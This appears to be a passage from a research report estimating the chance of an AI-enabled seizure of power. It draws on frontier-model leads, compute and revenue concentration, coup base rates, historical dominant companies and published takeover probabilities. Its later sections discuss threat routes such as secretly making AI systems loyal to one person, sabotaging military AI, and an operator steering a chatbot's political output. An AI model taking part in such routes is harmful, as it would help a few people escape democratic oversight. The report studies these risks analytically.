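The theory that one project will win also predicts that the time by which the leader is ahead will hold steady or grow as AI takes over research. Rivals took 130 days to match o1-mini, 56 to match GPT-5.2 Pro, and 84 to match GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These few leads show no growth, though errors in the scores could hide a slow trend.

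Rich latecomers have partly caught up. In April 2025 Meta's best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about as well as the leading model had seven months earlier. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which was four months behind the leader. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026. But neither Meta nor xAI has taken first place yet.

### Open-weight models

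Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best one sets a minimum for what a leader's opponents can use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far these models are behind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Published | Tests | How far behind |
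|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture | About 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 3 months |

The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. The institute had found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed on its tests.

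The gap may have widened again since then. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. In October, Epoch estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. This is at the upper end of the institute's range, though the two organisations use different tests.

The four-month figure for general capability is an average since January 2026, and Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 points. The lag looks somewhat longer in the July scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.4, which closed models had passed five months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, which closed models had passed seven months earlier. The lag has grown since its low point in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only about a month behind o1 by the same method.

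This method is sensitive to tiny differences in score, because the top score rises in steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, beat GPT-5 Pro by 0.2 points, so it counts as less than five months behind. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, it would have counted as six months behind.

Price matters too, because an opponent who can't match a leader's model may be able to run many more copies of a weaker one. The institute estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for $85. But if a model lacks a skill that one step requires, extra attempts may all fail at that step. The institute could not tell whether the open-weight models got stuck because they lacked such a skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

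### Chinese companies

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch's scores from July 2026 put Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, six months behind. *AI 2027* placed its fictional Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, which matches Epoch's estimate about as closely as the gap can be measured.

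Chinese companies made all of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so this evidence is largely the same as the evidence on the lag of open-weight models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, which The Decoder reported in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest tasks in developing attacks on the Chrome browser.

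Aschenbrenner normally thought a lead had to be at least a year to be decisive. A lag of about six months is about half that, but it would have been enough in Bostrom's example. Whether the American lead could become decisive therefore also depends on how fast AI improves itself.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, many of which maintain software that millions of people depend on, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

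In a test by the UK institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by May it had finished the UK cyber evaluation too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the UK institute's view that progress was not limited to one family of models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview earlier in April, so its public lead over OpenAI was at most 22 days. Its real lead may have been longer or shorter, because Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the announcement, but OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

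During those weeks Anthropic had something close to the exclusive access to powerful AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list as a risk factor for coups. It decided which organisations could use the model to protect themselves, and no law governed its choice. This gave it real power over other people's security, but only until a rival had a comparable model, and that power was very far from control of a society. The simulated network had no defenders who could notice the attack and respond, so completing the attack does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected army or government.

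Anthropic seems to have used much of its lead for defence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. An organisation usually discloses a flaw once it has a fix, so the increase suggests that the programme helped. But other strong models were available by June, and the count doesn't show which model found which flaw.

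Open-weight models took much longer to catch up than OpenAI did. GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If it was six to seven months behind at its release, as Epoch estimates, it at best matched the leading models of February 2026, before Mythos Preview. A closed developer can therefore lose its lead over another closed developer within weeks but keep its lead over the general public for half a year.

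An attacker can exploit the flaws Mythos Preview finds without having a model as capable. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security repair before users receive the update, and the code gives clues about the flaw. At the end of October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. If closed models find flaws faster, open-weight models could have more published repairs to work from, unless companies also deliver their updates faster.

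### Who has the computing power

Christiano argued against a runaway company on the grounds that progress comes mostly from computing power and other things that a developer has to buy. The distribution of these inputs may therefore show who could pull ahead later, whereas scores show who is ahead now.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is

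50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores higher than one with a few equals. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 in this example. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

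Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each owner's percentage share. The five companies would contribute about 890 to the index if their shares were equal, or about 1,060 if one had 25% and the other four split the rest equally. The remaining third would add about 110 if ten owners held equal shares of it. On these assumptions, ownership is moderately concentrated, and slightly more so than at the start of 2024, when five equal shares of 12% would have contributed 720.

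Ownership is more concentrated if the actor is a country rather than a company. The five companies are all American, so the United States has at least two-thirds of the total, and its share alone contributes about 4,400. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. This supports Christiano's view that a major power is more likely than a company to pull far ahead. Given China's small share, its lag of six or seven months is surprisingly short. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and learn from published research and from the answers of American models, and any of these could help explain the short lag.

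However, the American government would first have to gain control of its companies' chips, as the president does in *AI 2027*. At the end of 2025, no developer was near the 50% of the world's computing power that the fictional OpenBrain ends up with. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, under a quarter of the about 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's computing power.

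These shares are uncertain because companies rarely publish how many chips they run. The estimate of 16 million assumes that buyers need three months to start using new chips, and a longer delay would make the developers' share larger. Epoch AI also assigns a significant minority of the chips to unidentified owners. It began publishing estimates of each developer's use in September 2026, but *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five American developers so far.

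OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. OpenAI gets most of it from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index does not measure this dependence, which matters a great deal to whether a developer could use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else. If Anthropic tried to, Google, one of its main competitors, could switch off part of its computing power. The owner of the chips might be slow to notice such an attempt or might want to join it, but a developer that rents them needs the owner's cooperation every day. xAI, by contrast, owned most of its computing power before SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it.

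### Who has the revenue

On the available figures, revenue is more concentrated than computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have about 91% of these eight companies' revenue. If they split it equally, they contribute about 4,130 to the index, and six equal Chinese firms add only 14. An uneven split would raise the total, so the minimum is about 4,150, which is what 2.4 companies of equal size would produce. But the calculation leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from their advertising or software revenue. Including them would lower the index, perhaps by a lot.

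A large share of revenue has not protected anyone's lead so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $65 billion or more in August 2026, and they thought open-weight models could by then do many of the coding tasks that had produced it. Customers who can switch to a cheaper model limit what Anthropic can charge. But the revenue pays for chips, and a developer that earns ten times as much as its rivals can keep buying more of them even if its models are only a few months ahead.

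### Models and research out of public view

Epoch's index dates each model from its release, so a developer that waits longer before releasing looks further behind. Suppose company B releases a model one month after finishing it. Two months later, company A releases an equally good model that it finished six months before release. B looks two months ahead in the public record, but A had the capability three months before B. An error of that size is as large as most leads since 2024.

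Mythos Preview is a real example of the problem. Epoch's data include a row for it but no score, so it could not rank first in the recount. If it was better than GPT-5.4 Pro, the public leader when Anthropic announced it, Anthropic was ahead for at least part of April 2026, when the table gives OpenAI the lead. Anthropic announced the model and let a government institute test it, two things a developer that wanted to hide a lead would not do.

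It is also hard to tell from public data how much a developer's own AI speeds up its research. In Kokotajlo's model, the leader extends its lead by keeping its discoveries secret, and better AI could help it make more of them. According to Epoch, OpenAI researchers' use of AI for coding, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the doubling must soon slow.

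This measures how much AI the researchers use, and their research may be speeding up far less. Ten times as many coding agents do not produce ten times as many discoveries if researchers still have to check the results and wait for chips to run experiments. Without similar figures for Anthropic and Google, it is also impossible to tell whether OpenAI is gaining on them or all three are speeding up together. If one of them were increasing its lead and still releasing its best models, rivals would take longer and longer to match each one, but Epoch's scores to June 2026 do not show this.

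## How often states are seized and how long dominant firms last

Nobody has turned a lead in AI into control of a society, so a base rate has to come from other cases. Soldiers and officials have tried to seize governments more than 450 times since 1950, and about half succeeded. Companies have often dominated a market for decades, but very few have gone on to govern people.

### Coups since 1950

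Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

To get these figures, they merged 14 earlier lists and checked the doubtful events against newspapers and other records. They rejected about 800 of the 1,259 events. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases, another 167 were mostly plots and rumours, and 153 were attacks by rebels. They also left out 52 cases in which rulers seized extra powers for themselves.

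The world had about 75 independent states in 1950 and more than 190 in 2010, which adds up to roughly 9,000 country-years. The average country therefore had about a 2.5% chance of a successful coup in any one year, but the rate changed a great deal over time:

| Period | Successful coups per year | Approximate number of states | Yearly rate per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 and 1966, the peak years | 12 | 120 | 10% |
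| Mid- to late 1970s | 3 to 9 | 150 | 2 to 6% |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1.5 | 193 | 0.8% |
| 2020 to 2025 | about 2 | 195 | 0.9% |

The last row is a separate count of at least eleven successful coups, all in Africa except Myanmar's in 2021. Coup attempts became rarer after the 1960s, but their success rate did not fall. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 succeeded.

The NewsHawks, a news site, gives a later total of 475 coup attempts from Powell and Thyne's data, with the same success rate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies between 1945 and 2023. That is about 5.6 successes a year, compared with 3.7 in Powell and Thyne's data, so the choice of dataset alone can raise the base rate by half.

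Powell and Thyne's regional figures are a rough guide to the effect of income, since they do not break their data down by income. Europe had 12 coup attempts in 61 years, four of them successful, while Africa had 169 and the Americas 145. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated the effect of income directly for coups that ended a democracy. In one of his models, doubling a country's average income reduces the yearly risk of such a coup by a little over 40%, all else being equal.

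A successful coup is also much less than a takeover as defined at the start of this report, because others may soon reverse it. Argentina's armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1962, 1966 and 1976, but the country has been a democracy since 1983.

### Why a few hundred soldiers can be enough

Half of all coup attempts succeed, even though plotters rarely command most of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's many coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that a coup is usually a coordination problem. Most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers and ending up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they expect other officers to join.

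Suppose an officer thinks a coup will succeed with probability p. Being on the winning side is worth 1 to him. Staying loyal to a government that falls costs him 1, because he loses his job, and joining a coup that fails costs him 5, because he goes to prison. He does better by joining if

p − 5(1 − p) > (1 − p) − p,

which means that p has to be above 75%. But p depends mostly on what the other officers do. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails. If they all expect it to succeed, the same officers join and it succeeds, even if none of them has changed his mind about the government.

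The plotters' main task is therefore to make success look certain, so they try to seize the radio or television station early and announce that they are already in charge. High rank also helps, because a general can summon other commanders to a meeting and tell them what is happening. In Singh's data, attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while those led by the lowest ranks succeeded less than a third of the time.

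The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that high rank and a large force may not be enough to seize a state. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and state television news showed him standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Commanders could see that the outcome was uncertain, and the attempt collapsed after three days.

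If Singh is right, a small group needs much less force to seize power than to defeat the whole army, and AI might help it fake a broadcast or block a real one. But the group still depends on thousands of people who can change sides within hours, unless AI removes the need for their cooperation.

### Leaders who remove the limits on their own office

In a self-coup, an elected president or prime minister closes the legislature, suspends the constitution or otherwise removes the limits on his office. He already commands the army and the police, so he does not need to capture a television station. Alberto Fujimori carried out a self-coup in Peru in April 1992, with the army's support, and stayed in power until 2000. Other leaders remove these limits gradually, by changing election rules and filling the courts with supporters.

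Treisman classified how democracies have ended, using several country ratings. The Polity project scores political competition and the limits on rulers, the Lexical Index records whether elections are competitive, and Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties.

| Rating | Coup | Elected leader | Invasion or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, since the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
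| Lexical Index, since the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House, since 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Elected leaders now end democracies more often than soldiers do. Treisman found that this is mainly because coups have become much rarer, and that takeovers by elected leaders are not unusually common by historical standards. The base rate for coups still leaves out a large part of the danger. That part may be the most relevant to AI, since a head of government could order officials to use AI systems on his behalf.

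South Korea shows that an elected leader can try to seize power in a rich democracy. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Legislators got past them, some by climbing the fence, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon announced that he would lift it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Because the attempt failed, a count of democratic breakdowns would not include it.

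### Rich, old democracies

Most developers of advanced AI are in the United States, so it is an obvious country to forecast. Treisman estimated the risk that its democracy would fail using a survival model, a statistical method that estimates a democracy's chance of failing each year from factors such as its income, economic growth, age and past failures. With the latest data then available, he estimated the yearly chance at 0.04% using Polity's definition of democracy and 0.07% using that of V-Dem, a project based on expert ratings. Under Polity's definition, he estimated that democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018.

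The other two definitions give very different results. The chance of losing Freedom House's "free" rating was 0.6% a year, partly because a country can lose that rating and still hold elections the opposition might win. The chance of falling below the Lexical Index's threshold was 0.00002%.

These low numbers reflect a strong historical pattern. Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that failed with an average income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. (Dollar figures are adjusted for inflation and price differences between countries.) The United States had an average income of $55,000 in 2018 and, by most definitions, a much longer democratic history. In the model, its economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise its risk to that of Chile in 1972, which was only about 11%.

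Treisman also tested his method on events that were not in the data used to build it. A simple version, using data up to 1999, correctly predicted that 22 Polity democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. It did much worse with V-Dem's electoral democracies, predicting 19 failures when there were 40. In another test, he listed the 20 electoral democracies most at risk in 2019 and 2020, and the list included four of the seven that failed. A machine-learning model with about 450 variables had identified three.

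These tests show that the method is fairly good at telling fragile democracies from safe ones, but they can't show whether the risk for the safest countries is 0.04% or 0.4% a year. A 0.04% risk implies about one failure every 2,500 country-years, and there have been far too few rich, old democracies to check that.

Polity stopped rating the United States as a democracy in 2020, which may count as a democratic breakdown. Treisman thinks the change was inconsistent with Polity's own rules, though he accepts that a very rare event might have happened. Whether a breakdown occurred greatly affects the estimated risk. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the annual risk is 0.04% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. If a breakdown then occurs within two years, they should become about 85% sure that it is 2%.

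The more general objection is that a democracy's age may protect it less than it once did. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by AFT, an American teachers' union, reports that old democracies were virtually immune to military coups in the twentieth century, but their age did little to protect them from the recent wave of erosion by elected leaders. In more than 100 statistical models, economic inequality was consistently related to erosion, while average income had a smaller and less consistent effect. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) describes the United States as a wealthy, old and unequal democracy that is eroding, but asks whether it is dangerous to generalise from that one case.

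*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) still concludes that the probability of breakdown in the United States is extremely low. Part of the disagreement arises because erosion includes losses that leave a country democratic, whereas Treisman counts only falls below a threshold. Poland's democracy eroded without a takeover. By V-Dem's rating, it was no longer a liberal democracy in 2016, but its voters removed the governing party in 2023.

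### A 30-year probability for one country

The table uses the formula from the first section to turn yearly risks into 30-year risks for the United States, with different reference classes.

| Reference class or estimate | Yearly risk | 30-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups in all countries, 1950 to 2010 | 2.5% | 53% |
| Failures of all Polity democracies, 2000 to 2018 | about 1.2% | about 30% |
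| Successful coups in all countries, 2003 to 2010 | 0.8% | 21% |
| Treisman, loss of "free" rating | 0.6% | 17% |
| Successful coups in Europe, 1950 to 2010 | about 0.2% | about 6% |
| Treisman, V-Dem definition | 0.07% | 2% |
| Treisman, Polity definition | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Treisman, Lexical Index definition | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |

The highest estimate is almost 90,000 times the lowest. The rate for all countries is clearly too high for the United States, because most coups took place in poor countries with young institutions. The lowest estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that a country like the United States would keep competitive elections for about five million years on average.

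A simpler method is to look only at old democracies. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* counts 1,076 years in which a democracy was at least 50 years old, and no failures. That record is compatible with any risk from zero to about 0.28% a year, or up to 8% over 30 years. If the yearly risk were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many years.

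That range depends on a few judgements about old cases. In Polity's data, Greece fails in 1915 after 52 years, and in the Lexical Index, Venezuela fails in 2008 after 51. Adding one failure to the 1,076 years raises the upper limit to about 0.44% a year, or 12% over 30 years. The years are also not independent, because they come from a few countries that share allies and economic crises.

A forecaster who is unsure which reference class is right can take a weighted average of their rates. Giving 90% weight to Treisman's Polity estimate and 10% to the rate for all democracies produces a 30-year risk of about 4%. Nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from the 10% chance that age and wealth no longer protect the country, so small changes to Treisman's estimate would barely change the total.

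A few per cent over 30 years therefore seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of democratic breakdown in such a country, before allowing for AI. The chance of an irreversible takeover should be lower, because many breakdowns don't last.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Historical rates of takeover also apply to the future only if people can still resist about as well as they did in the past. Facial recognition in China is one of the few cases where researchers have measured whether AI changes people's ability to resist.

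In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They identified 7,837 companies that made facial-recognition AI and 28,023 of their contracts with police or other security agencies. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

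They found that unrest led the police to buy more AI, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases then rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, local forces hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

Whether AI reduced unrest is harder to measure because the police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police don't control. An algorithm chose the combinations of conditions, such as thunder and rain, that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then checked whether weather that favoured protest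 had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. For AI combined with cameras, the paper reports a reduction of one-half, but its coefficients imply about 60%. Cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local governments.

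This is good evidence that facial recognition helped the police, but the effect is modest and uncertain. In the simplest version of the test, the result for AI alone is on the border of statistical significance. The reduction of a quarter is in the weather's effect on protests, not in the number of protests. Only the weather was effectively random, so other differences between places with more and less AI might explain part of the result.

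Beraja and colleagues also found that companies benefited. Within two years of getting its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (49% more) than it otherwise would have, including products for private customers. The researchers therefore argue that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

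The study concerns a government already in power, so it is evidence about whether control lasts, not about how anyone might gain it. The lockdown protests of November 2022, after the period it covers, show that years of police purchases had not made protest impossible.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known company to have come to govern a large society. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and for its first 150 years it was mainly a trading business with a few fortified ports. Its charters allowed it to raise troops and wage war.

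In June 1757 Robert Clive, an East India Company officer, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had about 50,000. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. Clive won the Battle of Plassey with fewer than 30 of his men killed, and Mir Jafar became the new ruler. Singh's account of coups fits the battle well, because many of the defeated soldiers hardly fought.

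In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, which together had at least 20 million people. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By 1803 the Company had an army of nearly 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and had captured Delhi.

The Company managed this because it could borrow and tax more than its opponents, and because the Mughal empire had already broken up into rival states that rarely fought it together. Its officers in India could also start a war before anyone in London could stop them, since letters took about six months to arrive. The Company had no lasting technological lead. Indian rulers soon trained and equipped their infantry in the European way, and Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780.

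The British government gradually took control of the East India Company. A famine in Bengal, expensive wars and bad management left the Company close to bankruptcy, and in 1773 it needed a government loan of £1.4 million. Parliament imposed new rules that year and put the Company's political decisions under a government board in 1784. It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred India to the Crown.

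The East India Company gained control of tens of millions of people and kept it for about a century. When it lost power, those people did not become independent, because the British government ruled them for another 89 years. But the Company never took over Britain itself. Its army was thousands of miles from London, and Parliament had power over its shareholders, ships and legal rights.

A few other companies governed territory, including the Dutch East India Company in Java and the British South Africa Company in what is now Zimbabwe. They too had charters from a European state and ruled people far from it. They are weak precedents for a company seizing a modern state from within, but better ones for a company that takes over weaker countries while its own government approves of or ignores the takeover.

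### Standard Oil, IBM and Microsoft

Later dominant companies had more advanced technology but no armies.

| Company | Height of its dominance | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 90% of American oil refining around 1880 | New oilfields and rivals, then a court-ordered break-up in 1911 |
| IBM | About 70% of the computer market in the 1960s | Smaller computers, and a personal computer that others could copy |
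| Microsoft | Over 90% of operating systems for personal computers in the late 1990s | Antitrust rulings, the internet and smartphones |

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil bought up its competitors and got secret discounts from the railways. It also had so much political influence that the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd joked in 1881 that it had done everything to the Pennsylvania legislature except refine it. But oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere created new competitors, and by 1911 Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about 65%. The Supreme Court then broke it up into 34 companies.

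The American government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, when the market was already changing. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981. To release it quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, both of which could also sell to IBM's competitors. Other companies were soon making compatible machines, and in 1993 IBM lost about $8 billion.

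Microsoft became the new leader. In 2000 a judge ordered its break-up for illegally protecting its monopoly. An appeals court overturned the order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft still dominates operating systems for personal computers, but it failed to dominate smartphones, which became most people's main computers.

These companies stayed dominant for roughly 20 to 30 years, far longer than any lead in AI since 2023. But people remember them because they lasted unusually long, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical leader lasts. The government could also sue each of them, and customers eventually found alternatives. None tried to seize the government, so they provide no evidence of what would have happened if one had.

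### Concentration and staying on top

American business as a whole has become much more concentrated. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax statistics that group companies by size. Between 1931 and 2018, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The trend in sales was similar. Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services and retail.

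The number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the largest 0.1% grew from about 460 companies to about 5,800. A larger share for this group therefore does not mean that a few companies own everything. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the top 20 or so companies tend to find weaker trends. They also found no long-term rise in profits as a share of sales, and make no claim about whether competition has weakened.

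Concentration can also rise without the same companies staying on top. If the largest company always has 40% of a market but a different company takes its place every ten years, concentration doesn't fall even though no company dominates for more than a decade. The tax statistics don't show whether the leading companies change, because the data on individual companies are confidential.

The economist Mark Perry found that only 52 of the companies on *Fortune* magazine's first list of the 500 largest American industrial firms, published in 1955, were still on the list in 2019. On average, about 3.5% of the remaining companies dropped off each year. At that rate, about a third would still be there after 30 years. These figures overstate how many companies failed, because many merged with others and *Fortune* began to include service companies in 1995. But a company has to decline much further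 to fall off a list of 500 than to lose first place, so dominance probably ends sooner than a place on the list does.

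## Probabilities of takeover now on record, and how to test them

On 26 November 2026, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Other people have published figures from 10% to more than 50% for events that sound similar. The definitions, deadlines and conditions differ so much that comparing the figures is of little use. However, some of the figures rest on claims that anyone could check within three years.

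### Fewer than 25 people

The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems do what their controllers intend. Multiplying it by the chance that both conditions hold gives this scenario's contribution to the overall probability of takeover. That contribution is about 7% if the chance is 30%, and about 1% if it is 5%. Readers can differ this much and still agree with nonplus about what happens once the conditions are met.

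Nonplus estimated the probability of several routes to takeover separately. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders make up 8 of the 23 points.

History supports this ranking better than it supports the 23% figure. Elected leaders now end democracies more often than soldiers do, and no company has taken over the state that chartered it. The autocracy route looks harder on current evidence because Chinese companies' models have been six or seven months behind the best American ones, though a century is enough time to catch up.

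Splitting the total into routes makes it easier to criticise. A reader who would give the company routes 4% can lower the total to 19% without changing the other estimates. But the split doesn't cancel out errors that affect several routes. Anyone who overestimates the obedience of AI soldiers, for example, will overestimate the probability of every route that uses them.

The limit of 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo had 25 members from 2017 and 24 from 2022, so the forecast would come true if the 2022 Politburo ruled the world but not if the 2017 one did.

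### A coup in the United States

Tom Davidson wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Finnveden and Hadshar. Asked in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how likely such a coup was in the United States, he said 10% if he had to "pluck a number", and called it "very made up". He gave roughly the same figure for a takeover by AI itself.

Davidson said he arrived at 10% because he thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligence, that the government could gain a lot of control over how people use it, and that company heads will use their AI to increase their own influence at least a little. He said Elon Musk was already doing this by changing the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it promote political views Musk liked.

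Davidson thought two further steps were less likely, and suggested 40% for each. The first is that someone does something egregious, such as secretly making AI systems loyal to himself. The second is that the plan works technically, even though the armed forces use many different systems and have people looking for sabotage.

Two steps at 40% each give 16% together, so a total of 10% means the remaining, fairly likely steps have a combined probability of about 63%. As he talked, Davidson wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or the government and he might need to add the two probabilities. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%, so his estimate could almost double without any new evidence.

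Davidson set no deadline for his 10% probability of takeover. If it covers 30 years, the yearly rate is about 0.35%, and if it covers ten, about 1%. Even the lower rate is five times Treisman's estimate for the failure of American democracy under V-Dem's definition, so he must think that AI makes the historical record a poor guide.

Davidson's event is also much smaller than the one nonplus describes. A US dictator would not automatically control the world, although Davidson thinks a dictator would be more likely to try to take control of it than a government with divided power. He thinks China and Russia are at greater risk than the United States because their rulers already face few limits.

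### A simulation of stable autocracy

*concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post written for LessWrong in 2026, gives a probability of more than 50% that the current path leads to stable autocracy. More specifically, it estimates a 55 to 65% chance that within 20 years at most ten entities will control more than 60% of the world's effective economic power, in a way that reinforces itself and that voters can't reverse.

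The estimate draws on a simulation in which AI companies gain power as their models improve and replace workers. The public takes about a year and a half to recognise the problem, and legislators take another two and a half years to act. Meanwhile the companies lobby to weaken the laws. The remaining restraint is

policy strength × (1 − capture),

where capture is the share of a law's effect that lobbying removes. If the laws are at half of full strength and capture is 85%, only 7.5% is left. In every scenario the writer ran, the restraint was below 8% by the time the companies held 60% of the power. In the main scenario, the last chance to intervene passes around 2027.

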